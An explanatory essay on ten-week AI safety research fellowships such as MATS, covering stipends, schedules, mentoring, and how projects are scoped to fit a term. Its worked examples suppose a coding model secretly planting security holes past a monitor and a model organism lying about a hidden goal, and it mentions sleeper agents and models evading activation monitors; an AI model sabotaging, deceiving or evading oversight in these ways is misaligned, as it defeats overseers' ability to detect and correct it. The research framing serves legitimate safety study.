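# Ten-Week AI Safety Research Fellowships and How Projects Are Fitted to One Term

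## What a ten-week fellowship is and what has to fit into it

A research fellowship in AI safety is a short, funded term in which a newcomer to the field carries out a research project under an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or by pursuing aims nobody intended. One of the larger programs, MATS (formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), runs mainly in Berkeley, California, and in London. Between late 2021 and early 2026, it supported more than 500 fellows with more than 100 mentors.

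The mentors are working researchers who supervise on the side. In autumn 2026 they came from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from smaller groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. One or more mentors with a common research agenda form a "stream", and applicants apply to streams much as they would to PhD supervisors. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that the program accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter, and that 95% of mentors would have taken the time for one more fellow from their own projects. MATS has since grown from 63 fellows in that cohort to 98 in summer 2025 and 120 in summer 2026.

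### Who pays, and for how long

In autumn 2026, a MATS fellow received a stipend of $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for compute, the computing power used to train and run models. MATS also covered housing, meals and travel, and gave each fellow a research manager, who met with them regularly to discuss planning, progress and obstacles. MATS is a nonprofit, so the money comes from funders, and how much they give depends partly on which mentors they like. Funding also limits how many fellows MATS can take. When MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023-24, the savings made room for about 18 more fellows, according to Rocket and colleagues.

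The main phase, the fixed first term in which fellows choose and begin a project, has varied in length. It was 8 weeks in summer 2023, 10 in winter 2023-24 and summer 2025, 12 in summer 2026, and 10 in the autumn term that ran from September 28 to December 4, 2026. That autumn cohort was the first under a new schedule of three cohorts a year, which may be why the term went back to 10 weeks. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension after the main phase.

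Other programs differ in length and even more in hours. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, according to its *Research program for AI risks*. Its 2025 listing, *Mentor*, describes it as a volunteer program with compulsory midterm and final reports. AI Safety Camp is also remote and forms teams around projects proposed by a research lead. It is funded by donations, and planned to use them to give each project in its twelfth edition up to $1,000 for tools and compute.

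The full-time programs pay substantial stipends. ERA, in Cambridge, England, offers £10,000 for ten weeks (*About the Fellowship*) and tells employed applicants that they will need to take leave (*Frequently Asked Questions*). GovAI, a London institute for research on AI governance, pays £12,000 for twelve weeks (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*). Pivotal runs for nine weeks in London. Anthropic funds fellows to work on its research priorities. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it set the stipend at $3,850 a week, more than three times the MATS rate, but without the housing and meals that MATS provides. UChicago lists the Anthropic program as four months of full-time research.

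The last column of the table is an estimate. It multiplies weeks by weekly hours and counts a full-time week as 40.

| Program | Length | Hours | Expected output | Total hours (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 40 a week | Research plan midway, presentation at the end | 400 |
| SPAR | 3 months | 5–20 a week | Midterm and final report, Demo Day | 65–260 |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | Full-time | Usually a paper or policy brief | 360 |
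| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | Full-time | Symposium talk and a written output | 400 |
| GovAI, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Full-time | Report, article, op-ed or blog post | 480 |
| AI Safety Camp, 2025 | 3 months (15 weeks by its dates) | At least 10 a week for leads | Final presentation | 150 or more |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Full-time | Public output, such as a paper | About 690 |

Ten weeks is a somewhat arbitrary length for a fellowship. ERA ran an eight-week program in early 2026, according to the listing *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, and has since lengthened it. Anthropic's program began as a six-month pilot and is now shorter.

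### One term, week by week

Most streams open with the choice of a project. In the stream that Anthropic's mentors run together, researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some of them out, and assignments follow in week 2, according to MATS. Approaches varied in the summer 2026 stream descriptions from MATS. One mentor, who works on the conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI systems, aimed to settle on a topic with each fellow by week 2. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks planned to assign the direction themselves, so fellows would not need time to choose one.

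Some fellows arrive with a project already under way. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) at Google DeepMind, ran a remote training period of about a month before the winter 2023-24 term. It ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda accepted ten of the 30 participants, and the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects during the term.

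Other events begin in the first week. That winter MATS held a discussion group in each of the first seven weeks, usually for an hour or an hour and a half, on questions of strategy such as how AI safety researchers should set priorities. It also put on 12 seminars with guest speakers, workshops on planning and on burnout, weekly sessions of short talks, a career fair, and lunches, dinners and socials. Fellows could and did skip many of these events. The median fellow went to four of the seven discussions, and Rocket and colleagues found that more than half of fellows would have liked fewer discussions.

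The research plan is due at about week 5, halfway through the term. Each fellow describes a risk from AI and a project that would help reduce it. MATS staff ran a workshop and office hours to help with the plan, and many fellows reused parts of it in grant applications for the months after the term. Weeks 6 to 9 are for experiments, or for proofs and drafting in streams that run no experiments.

Week 10 is set aside for the symposium. In winter 2023-24 it lasted two days, and fellows gave ten-minute talks to their peers and to researchers from the Bay Area, with practice sessions beforehand. By summer 2025 the cohort was too large for that format, so MATS held ten spotlight talks and a poster session for all the projects.

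The figures below are an estimate of how much of the ten weeks is research. They are based on the winter 2023-24 calendar and the later pitch-and-trial week, with guesses where those don't provide enough information.

| Taken out of ten weeks | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival, pitches, trying out projects | 1 | Assignment in week 2 |
| Writing the research plan | 0.5 | Guess |
| Symposium and preparation for it | 1 | Two days of talks, three days' preparation (guess) |
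| Seminars, discussions, workshops, check-ins, career fair | 1 | About four hours a week (guess) |
| **Left for research** | **6.5** | |

Six and a half weeks is about 260 hours. A fellow who gets a project on the first day and skips most of the talks might have eight weeks for research, while one who needs two weeks to settle on a topic, attends everything and writes a grant application on the side might have five. Fellows who work evenings will get more done in either case. Research time also includes meetings with the mentor, debugging, and waiting for models to train, so fellows spend even less time learning something new about the question.

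A fellow has only about three of the six and a half weeks to gather evidence before the research plan is due, and then about three and a half weeks to carry it out.

Changing the length of the term changes research time by a larger proportion, because choosing, planning and presenting a project take about two and a half weeks however long the term is. If events take another tenth of the term, fellows have about 4.7 weeks for research in an 8-week term, 6.5 in a 10-week term and 8.3 in a 12-week term. By this estimate, the summer 2026 term was 50% longer than the summer 2023 term but gave fellows about 75% more research time.

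### Cutting a project to size, and replacing its question

Mentors and fellows have to narrow their projects to fit the term. AI Safety Camp asks people proposing a project whether a remote team could do it in three months, and suggests picking a smaller sub-goal if the project is very ambitious. ERA promises to help its fellows scope something "ambitious but achievable". Narrowing a project is good practice, and any competent PhD supervisor does the same. It becomes a problem when the narrower project no longer helps answer the question that motivated it.

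Suppose a fellow wants to know whether a monitor, a second AI model that reads a coding model's written reasoning, would catch the coding model sabotaging its own code. The full question covers many models and many kinds of sabotage, including sabotage by models that try to hide it. To fit the term, the fellow takes one freely available model, one kind of sabotage (a planted security hole) and 200 programming tasks, and trains the model to plant holes without drawing attention to them. If the monitor misses a third of the holes, that is evidence against this kind of monitoring, while catching nearly all of them would be weak evidence in its favor. Either result would be narrow but would still help answer the full question.

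Now suppose that building those tasks proves slow, so in week 3 the fellow instead instructs a model to write reasoning that openly announces sabotage, mixes these texts with ordinary ones, and tests whether the monitor can tell them apart. The monitor classifies 99% of them correctly, and the fellow has a clear result and a finished poster. But a model attempting sabotage would be unlikely to announce it. The monitor would have scored 99% whether or not monitoring works against a model that conceals sabotage, so the result doesn't answer the original question.

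One rough test is to ask, before running anything, how each possible result would change one's opinion on the original question. If no result would change it, the project is about something else. The test is harder to apply to a proxy problem, an easier problem that researchers study in the hope that the answer carries over to the one that matters. The project with the announced sabotage is a proxy problem, and so is any study of today's models for the sake of future ones. Some proxies do carry over, but a fellow in week 2 often cannot know whether a given one will.

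A term of about ten weeks may draw mentors and fellows toward small, clean problems, meaning narrow questions with a clear measure of success and a result likely within the term. If it does, it is unclear how often those problems replace more important ones, and whether a funded extension undoes the effect. The deadline could also help, by making people test an ambitious idea in the first two weeks and drop it if it fails. A fellow who expects an extension may treat the ten weeks as a first stage and feel little pressure from the deadline.

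### Producing research and training researchers

Whether a small project is a fault also depends on what the fellowship is for. One aim is to produce research that reduces the risks from AI, and another is to train people who will do such research later. LASR Labs, a 13-week program in which teams of three or four write a paper together, leans toward producing research. It recommends itself to people who want a program built "end to end" around writing and submitting a paper.

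MATS puts training first. Rocket and colleagues state its purpose as expanding the supply of AI safety researchers, and it tries to give them depth in one specialism, breadth across the field, and taste, meaning good judgment about research direction. But it also selects mentors for their research. It first considers how far a mentor's agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, and it describes its choice of mentors as a portfolio of research bets.

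A small project can be very good training. A fellow who takes a narrow question from first idea to public talk in ten weeks has gone through the whole research cycle once, including the tedious parts. If the question is far too big, the fellow may finish the term with an unfinished codebase and little to show a future employer. The invented project on announced sabotage would teach a fellow useful skills, such as building a dataset, running a monitor and presenting a result, but the field would learn almost nothing from it.

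Even as training, small projects have a weakness, because fellows whose mentor has already narrowed the question get little practice in judging which sub-questions to investigate or when to give up on a line of work. MATS includes both skills in its definition of taste. These fellows may well go on to good jobs in the field, and the training would then have succeeded even if nobody needed the answer to their question.

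## How mentors and fellows choose a project that can finish

Almost all public information about how fellows end up with their projects comes from people who run the programs or mentor in them. They describe their practices and advice but rarely mention the projects they considered and turned down, so it is hard to tell how often the length of the term determined the choice. Their descriptions do show at which points a project can be scaled down.

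### Who picks the topic

Rocket and colleagues found three ways of choosing projects at MATS in winter 2023-24. Some mentors assigned a topic, some offered a list of possibilities, and some shaped the fellow's own idea, which was the most common approach. A stream could combine these. For example, mentors from New York University told applicants they could pick one of the mentors' projects at the start of the term, or propose their own if it suited a mentor's interests.

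SPAR mostly assigns projects, because its mentors write the project descriptions before fellows join. In one project listed for spring 2026, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT planned a benchmark (a standard test) of how well models infer what a user wants over several turns of conversation, compared with humans. Fellows who join that project know from the first day what to measure and what to compare it with. According to MATS, fellows in the Anthropic mentors' shared stream try out several project pitches, but each project's primary mentor makes the main decisions at its milestones.

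Mentors and fellows sometimes have different expectations about how much direction the mentor will give. In *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, a fellow from the summer 2023 cohort recalled people who wavered in the first weeks because they had expected direction, while their mentors expected them to find their own. Others got a ready-made project and would have liked more say. The fellow's rough impression was that junior mentors wanted collaborators to help develop their research, while senior mentors wanted either someone to run experiments or someone who needed little guidance.

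A ready-made project saves perhaps two weeks of a ten-week term, at the price of most of the practice in choosing.

### Two hours a week

That winter, fellows estimated how much time their mentors spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2 hours and the mean was 3, so a few fellows got far more than the rest. Two hours a week is 20 hours over the term, compared with about 400 hours of the fellow's time. Neel Nanda offered less in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025). Each pair of fellows would get an hour and a half a week for 12 weeks, or 18 hours shared between two people.

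According to Nanda, a short weekly meeting with a mentor can be enough because some research skills, such as choosing a good problem or noticing a dead end, take years to learn but only minutes to use. The mentor can "lend" these skills to the fellow during the meeting.

This works best on topics the mentor knows. A mentor who has worked on a topic for years can look at a graph and recognize a common bug, or remember that another group tried the same thing last spring. On an unfamiliar topic, the mentor would first have to read the papers, and two hours a week isn't enough time for that. Limited supervision time therefore favors projects close to the mentor's existing work. One MATS mentor, commenting on *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, wanted help with existing projects or new ones "pretty close to topics I'm thinking about", and advised people who planned to develop their own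 ideas from scratch to look elsewhere.

Mentors have a second reason to keep projects close to their own research. Of the mentors Rocket and colleagues surveyed, 74% said that mentoring took time from projects they pursued outside MATS. A fellow working on a related question may make up for some of that time, although many mentors found that their agendas advanced less than they had hoped. Close projects can also save work, since the Anthropic mentors share infrastructure and their fellows do not have to build everything themselves.

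A project chosen this way can still be important. A modest piece of a good research agenda may well matter more than an independent idea a newcomer has in the first week, and one fellow that winter admitted that they would have done much less valuable research alone. The closer a project is to the mentor's agenda, the more its value depends on the value of that agenda.

Research managers make up for some of the missing hours. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, they help "scope out and structure research direction". But when Rocket and colleagues asked which skills research managers could develop, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested more research experience. A research manager can notice that a project is two weeks behind, but may not be able to judge which part to drop.

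### Tests before the term

In some streams, the choice of project begins with the application. For winter 2023-24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. Another mentor, Jessica Rumbelow, asked what one could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone.

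By 2025 the task in Nanda's stream had grown to about 12 hours, with a limit of 20. The best 32 or so applicants then entered a paid five-week online phase. They spent three weeks part-time, reading and trying projects of a few days each, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. The eight or so people with the best sprint projects went on to the 12-week term. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced the same five-week phase for the following cohort.

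Nanda's fellows carry their sprint projects into the term, so much of the work of finding a project that fits is done before the term starts. The two full-time weeks of the sprint give each fellow about 80 hours, which adds roughly 30% to the 260 hours that a ten-week term leaves for research. By then, they also know that the project produces results. In summer 2025, Nanda helped eight to ten people who had not got into the term write papers from their sprint projects, and five found other mentors at MATS.

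But a sprint selects projects as well as people. If a question takes a month to produce its first informative result, a pair working on it will have nothing to show after two weeks and will probably lose to a pair with a quicker question. Nanda looks for taste and skepticism as well as speed, and says that the ideal application "teaches me something new", so a trivial result should not win either. Slow problems are still at a disadvantage, however important they are. The effect of a short deadline is easier to see here than at any other step in choosing a project, but most streams do not hold a sprint, and the effect may not be as strong elsewhere.

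For summer 2026, MATS also tried to test judgment directly. In a test used for many of the experimental streams, 393 applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis of the program's data, compared their scores with mentors' decisions. When an applicant whom a mentor ranked was paired with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors were choosing applicants, not projects, so this is at best weak evidence that high scorers would pick better questions.

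Applications in general were weak predictors of how fellows would do. In the same set of analyses, MATS (2026) found that they explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A mentor who can't predict how a new fellow will do has good reason to start them on a bounded project.

### A day's experiment before a term's commitment

In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has mentored many MATS fellows, described two ways to choose a project. One is to start from a problem and look for an approach that would make progress on it. The other is to start from a technique or an odd result that seems promising, follow it, and work out along the way which problem it helps with. Perez uses both, and often switches between them within a project.

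In the second approach the pilot is short, sometimes a few messages to a model and usually no more than a day or two of experiments. Perez then writes up the results and the motivation, sends the document to people whose judgment he respects, and uses their reactions to decide whether to continue. A slower version is to write a two-page document describing the problem, a possible solution and the experiments. At that stage, he says, the most useful comment is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely. A fellow who writes the two pages in week 1 can get that comment then, which is much less painful than getting it at the symposium.

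Perez also sees it as a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day, because the researcher cannot run it overnight and look at the result in the morning. He considers a loop of more than a week a red flag, along with a month of setup before the first experiment. He allows exceptions for ideas good enough to justify the extra time, and suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, may have been one. In a ten-week term, a month of setup would take more than half of the research time, so a fellow can hardly ever make that exception.

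A faster method can sometimes fix a slow loop without changing the research question. Perez once wanted tests of whether models would say that they sought power. Contractors wrote the examples, but each round took about a week, and the instructions needed repeated correction. He then spent a weekend getting language models to write the tests and ended up with hundreds. A fellow should look for a faster method before cutting a project down, because it keeps the project just as relevant, provided the data it produces is good enough.

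A shorter checklist comes from Dane Sherburn, a former MATS fellow, in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*. About half of it concerns whether the work will get done:

- Will there be feedback in the first day or week?
- Can the experiments use existing models, without slow training runs?
- Are the data, compute and money available, and how soon?
- Does the project fit the time one is willing to give it?
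- How easy would it be to leave?

The other heuristics are a believable account of how the project reduces risk, a question one can explain in a few sentences, an approach whose possible results would change one's mind, a mentor who can help, personal excitement, and possible harms. Sherburn doesn't weight the heuristics. A fellow can answer the practical questions within a week but may not know for years whether a project reduces risk. Someone who scores five projects on all eleven heuristics will therefore probably trust the practical scores more and unintentionally favor easier projects.

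The number of hours a fellow works each week also limits how big a project can be. Perez guesses that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes almost nothing, because meetings, reading and remembering where things stood use up the time. At 30 hours, he guesses, about ten are useful. This seems too pessimistic for a part-time program like SPAR, where the mentor has already framed the question, but it suggests that a part-time project should be less than half the size of a full-time one. Full-time fellows often work far more than 40 hours. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow from the early 2026 cohort thought that most of the others worked 10 to 12 hours each weekday and some hours at weekends. Ten weeks at 60 hours is as much time as fifteen weeks at 40, which can make room for a project that would otherwise be too big.

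### The research plan, and when to give up

In winter 2023-24, ten former fellows graded the research plans. Each plan could earn up to 20 points for its account of the risk, 40 for its theory of change (the steps by which the work would reduce that risk) and 40 for its planned activities and outputs. The median scores were 15, 32 and 32, and the median total was 76 out of 100.

Of the plan's 100 points, 60 went to the reasons for doing the project. But the plan came halfway through the term, too late to have much effect on which project a fellow chose. Most fellows had been working on something for weeks by then, and a fellow with three weeks of results is likely to write a theory of change that leads to those results. Writing the plan is still useful practice, and it can expose a project with no good reason behind it.

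The grades are also weak predictors of how the work goes. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, from the same unsigned set of analyses, compared plan scores with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. The rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order, were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The correlations between plan scores and later publications were close to zero, but fellows in the last cohort had finished only about two months before the analysis and had had little time to publish.

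The plan graders may have been right despite the low correlations. Mentors' ratings mostly reflected one general impression of the fellow, so a mentor might rate someone highly for careful work on an unimportant question. The analysis similarly suggests that a project's contribution to reducing risk is distinct from the fellow's skill in carrying it out. If so, a program can't use mentors' ratings to find out whether its projects matter.

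Fellows also have to decide, more than once, whether to continue a project. Nanda's September 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, advises people moving up to full projects to work in sprints of one or two weeks and to change direction after each one unless the project looks truly promising. For early practice projects, Nanda suggests trying another approach after two hours without learning anything, and finding another problem after two or three dead ends.

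In a fellowship, that advice is only usable early on. Six and a half weeks of research fit three to six sprints, and the guide also warns that working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. A fellow who drops the first idea at the end of week 3 can still do a decent second project. After the research plan, about three and a half weeks remain, and anyone who starts again has to learn new code and new literature in that time. From that point the fellow can realistically only continue or shrink the project, and is most tempted to replace the question with an easier one.

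Perez thinks the most common trap is a project that keeps making some progress, but too slowly, so that it always seems worth another week. He suggests keeping a specific alternative in mind, ideally already written up in two pages, and asking which of the two deserves that week. He advises junior researchers against running two projects at once. However, Nanda warns in *My research process* that someone who switches constantly never explores anything properly and learns nothing.

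### A worked example: catching a model in a lie

Suppose a fellow arrives with a broad question about whether developers could catch a model deceiving them by reading its internals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. All the figures in this example are invented.

The fellow first narrows the project from deception to lying. Deception also includes misleading truths, convenient silence and deliberately poor work, which are very hard to label. A lie, meaning a false statement that the model has the information to identify as false, is easier to label. But a capable model might deceive people for a long time without telling an outright lie, and the narrower project does not cover that.

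The fellow then chooses a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, because outsiders usually cannot read the internals of the strongest commercial models. This also keeps the experiment cheap. The drawback is that a larger model, trained differently, might represent its lies in another way.

The fellow then needs lies to detect. When a model says something false in ordinary use, it is often unclear whether it lied or was mistaken, so there is no answer key. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* names this as a core difficulty in building a lie detector and recommends model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have some flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it. Using one that another group has released might save two weeks of training and debugging. But this cut sacrifices more than any earlier one, because a lie that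 researchers put in with a short burst of training could leave a much cleaner trace than one that a model picked up by itself.

The fellow keeps just one of the many ways to read a model's internals, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that scores lying by computing a weighted sum of the internal numbers. A probe trains in minutes, so the fellow can run several experiments a day. The fellow trains it on lies that the model tells when instructed to lie, which are easy to produce in bulk, and tests it on the model organism's lies about its hidden goal, which nobody in the conversation asked for. A second model that reads only the conversation serves as the comparison. A failed probe would be little evidence about other detectors, but the project still addresses the hardest part of the original question, which is whether a detector that works on lies told on instruction also works on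 lies nobody requested.

The fellow could cut the project further by testing the probe on more instructed lies of the same type as the training examples. This would take two weeks and would probably produce a score near 99%.

To see why that cut is a mistake, let *p* be the probability the fellow initially assigns to the claim that reading internals would catch real deception. Let *a* be the chance of a good score if it would, and *b* the chance of a good score if it would not. By Bayes' rule, the result will change the fellow's probability by 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) on average. Since *p* is the same for every version of the project, the fellow can compare versions by multiplying *a* − *b* by the chance of finishing in the term.

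| Version of the project | Chance of finishing | *a* − *b* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deception, strongest models, many detectors | 2% | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Lies only | 5% | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| One downloadable model | 15% | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Lies from a released model organism | 45% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| One probe, tested on unrequested lies | 70% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| One probe, tested on instructed lies | 95% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

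The fellow should stop narrowing the project when the next cut would reduce the chance of finishing multiplied by how informative the result would be. Suppose the fellow is 30% confident at first that reading a model's internals would work for detecting lies. In a project that tests unrequested lies, suppose the chance of a good score is 70% if the method works and 20% if it doesn't. A good score then raises the fellow's confidence to 60%, and a bad one lowers it to 14%. With instructed lies, those chances might be 97% and 93%, so a good score raises confidence only to 31%. By this measure, narrowing the project to instructed lies makes it about as uninformative as attempting the whole question and almost certainly not finishing.

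Nobody knows these numbers in week 2, but the fellow and mentor can separately write down their guesses before the first experiment and discuss any large differences. The calculation also counts an unfinished project as worthless, which is too harsh if the fellow can finish it later, and it leaves out what the fellow learns from doing the project.

In a one-day pilot, the fellow asks the model organism fifty questions about its hidden goal to check that it lies. If it lies only occasionally, there is time to find another model organism. By week 3, the fellow should have a first score for how well the probe detects lies the model wasn't told to tell. If the probe misses most of them, the fellow will want to go back to instructed lies, where the probe looks excellent. Nanda's guide advises against this kind of switch because it ranks a well-analyzed negative result far above a poorly supported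 positive one.

### Narrow papers and large risks

*How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* recommends keeping a paper narrow, with one to three claims, because readers will not remember more. In a comment on *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, another researcher argues that students overvalue ambitious projects, and recommends repeating someone else's paper with better analysis as an unglamorous way to become an expert quickly. Someone who replied doubts that overvaluing ambitious projects is the usual mistake among graduate students at top computer science departments, who may already lean toward straightforward projects, but agrees that many early MATS fellows made it.

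The other advice is to begin from the risk. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, urges researchers to work directly on problems that must be solved for advanced AI to go well, and to check their progress on proxy tasks. Nanda, who leads the team, takes the same approach with fellows. The description in MATS's *Summer 2026* starts from the obstacles between the present and where researchers want to be when human-level AI arrives.

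Much of the conflict disappears when a fellow separates the question from the paper. The fellow should choose the question based on the risk, and can then write a narrow paper that answers one part of it. The probe project, for example, started from a large question and makes a single claim.

People still disagree about whether to begin from the risk at all. A critic who commented on Perez's interview called his method a recipe for "very mediocre projects". The critic argued that researchers who choose whatever looks quick and whatever other people are discussing will publish reliably, but that someone else would have done much the same work anyway. Perez replied that his advice suits people who think there are already promising agendas with too few people carrying them out, and that anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor should ignore it. He also said he values starting from a problem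 and has done so himself, for example in the work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behavior that survived safety training. For that project, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent about a week just thinking about which kind of failure would be worth demonstrating.

For fellows, this question usually has a fairly clear answer. Their mentor has a research agenda and chose to mentor partly to get more of it done. If MATS has picked the mentor well, a quick project within that agenda is a reasonable bet, and the critic's objection applies mainly to fellows who choose alone. Perez similarly says that starting from whatever looks promising works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor supplies the direction.

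Starting from the risk can also go wrong. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to give a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, citing Darwin and Newton as examples. This is a fair objection to demanding a theory of change from every researcher, but it has less force for a ten-week project, which is unlikely to produce a breakthrough of that kind. For exploratory work, Google DeepMind has a looser rule, which is to start from a setting that would be useful under many assumptions. A fellow without a firm theory of change could reasonably follow it.

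### What AI agents change

Fellows already get more done with AI than they used to. In September 2025, Nanda was struck by how much better recent fellows were than those from six months earlier, and credited a good part of the difference to better language models. Since then, models have gone from helping with code to doing whole tasks.

As a rough estimate, suppose half of a fellow's 260 research hours go to tasks of about three hours each, or about 43 tasks. If agents complete half of them without help (a guess), the fellow saves about 65 hours. If checking each attempt takes half an hour, the fellow spends about 22 hours on checking and gains about 43 hours overall, or roughly one extra 40-hour week on top of six and a half. This probably understates the gain, since agents also work overnight and several can run at once. But agents cost money, which may leave less of the fellow's compute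 budget for experiments.

Whether a project can finish depends on the type of work as much as the amount. Goodfire, an interpretability company, observes in its undated post *You and Your Research Agent* that most agents suit software development better than experiments. But agents could already do some experimental work in September 2025, when Nanda's guide reported that even basic agents could solve auditing games, which are exercises in finding a flaw that researchers have deliberately given a model.

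An auditing game has a known answer and a clear measure of success, like the small, clean problems that fit a short term. A fellow who spends ten weeks on such a problem may be doing work that AI agents could do faster, which would be a poor use of the fellow's research time.

Judging which research is worth doing is probably harder to hand over to AI agents than running experiments, because there is no quick way to score whether a question was worth asking. Fellows are newcomers, so they may not be good at it either. But if agents take over more of the experiments, a program that trains researchers has more reason to let fellows practice choosing questions, rather than assigning them a question and having them run the experiments.

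Small projects still have some value as training, because someone who has never debugged a probe will have trouble noticing when a probe built by an agent is broken. This is a better reason to start with a few days of small exercises, like those Nanda sets before the sprint, than to spend ten weeks on a small project.

Fellows could use the time they save to undo some of the cuts. In the example, agents could run several kinds of detector on several model organisms, while the fellow checks the results and looks for lies that do not resemble the training data. If agents made both versions 80% likely to finish, the larger project, with many detectors, would be the better choice, scoring 0.44 against 0.40 for the single probe. Agents would help much less with undoing the first two cuts, because a fellow would still have to work out how to recognize deception that involves no lie and would lack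 access to the internals of the strongest models.

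## What the lists of fellowship projects show

Several programs publish lists of their fellows' projects, usually with each project's title, mentor and topic, and sometimes a short abstract. The lists cover most of a cohort, including fellows whose work never becomes a paper, so they are the best public record of what fellows work on.

For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Pranjal Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labeled each by research theme. Garg had read many of these lists as an applicant and wanted to know which topics the field was training its next researchers in. Garg considers a fellowship project "more like a bet than a menu", unlike a mentor's research agenda.

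Projects are awkward to count across programs because the entries differ in size. A MATS stream can include several fellows with separate projects, while a SPAR entry is a single project, so counting each entry once gives a part-time SPAR project the same weight as a full-time MATS stream with several fellows. Some projects also fit more than one theme. SPAR listed a project on the geopolitics of middle powers under both international governance and US-China governance. A project in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) concerns legitimacy in AI alignment and the threat of authoritarianism, which one reader might classify as alignment and another as governance. AI Safety Camp (2025) also included a plan for a YouTube channel of short videos, which is not research in the usual sense.

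Theme counts help applicants see which research areas have the most mentors. They are much less useful for judging whether projects are small, because a two-week test of one probe and a five-year attempt to explain a whole network would both count as interpretability.

### Interpretability at MATS

Comparisons within one program avoid some of these problems. MATS estimated the share of its fellows' research on each topic in winter 2023-24 and the shares it expected for the next summer. The summer 2025 column below is an estimate from the project list in MATS (2025), made by dividing the number of fellows named on each track's posters by the cohort of 98.

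| Topic | Winter 2023-24 | Summer 2024 (planned) | Summer 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 16% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |

Evaluations test what models can do and how they behave. Oversight research is about how to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, and control research is about how to prevent damage even if a model is trying to cause it.

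The change was at least partly deliberate. Rocket and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability, the subject of 37% of the winter talks, was over-represented. They planned to reduce it and support more work on evaluations, oversight and control. By summer 2025 interpretability had fallen by more than half and oversight and control had nearly doubled, while evaluations had barely changed.

A few mentors can have a large effect on these percentages. Neel Nanda supervised ten of the 63 fellows in winter 2023-24. Without them, interpretability would have been about 34% of that cohort's research instead of 44%. In summer 2025, he supervised eight of the 16 fellows on interpretability posters. If a mentor with that many fellows takes a term off, the topic can appear to have become less popular.

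Some of the decline may also come from labeling. At least four of the 2025 posters in other tracks involve looking inside models, including one on whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their internal activity. Counting those four as interpretability would raise its share to about 20%, which still leaves most of the decline. Six posters, spread over three tracks, are about models' written reasoning and whether people can rely on it, so the track labels also obscure a topic that was popular that summer.

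The comparison is hard to extend to 2026 because MATS now groups its streams differently. Its tracks for autumn 2026 are empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. An interpretability project could be in the empirical track or, if it is mathematical enough, the theory track.

None of this shows that projects became larger or smaller. Control research also has many small, well-defined problems, such as measuring how many planted security holes a monitor catches. A program could replace half its interpretability projects with control projects without making its fellows' questions any broader or narrower.

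### What fellows deliver

Sorting projects by what they deliver is slightly more informative. The table below covers the 63 posters from summer 2025 in every track except security, with one category for each poster, based on its title and abstract:

- A benchmark or tool is a test, test environment or piece of software for other people to use.
- A demonstration or measurement is evidence about whether, how often or why a model behaves in some way.
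- A method is a technique for detecting or changing behavior, or for checking what an AI system or its developer is doing.
- Theory is a formal framework or a mathematical analysis.
- A policy or strategy paper is an argument, scenario, forecast or recommendation.

A paper that fits two categories is counted under the one that best matches its title. For example, one abstract describes both why narrow training can make a model broadly harmful and how to control the effect, but the paper counts as a demonstration because its title states the finding.

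| Track | Benchmark or tool | Demonstration or measurement | Method | Theory | Policy or strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and strategy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Oversight and control | 2 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **25** | **21** | **5** | **7** |

A second person applying the same rule would probably move several posters, mostly between demonstrations and methods. Those two categories would still make up most of the posters, since they now account for 46 of the 63. Only five posters are theory, all in the agency track, which covers research on how goal-directed systems reason and interact.

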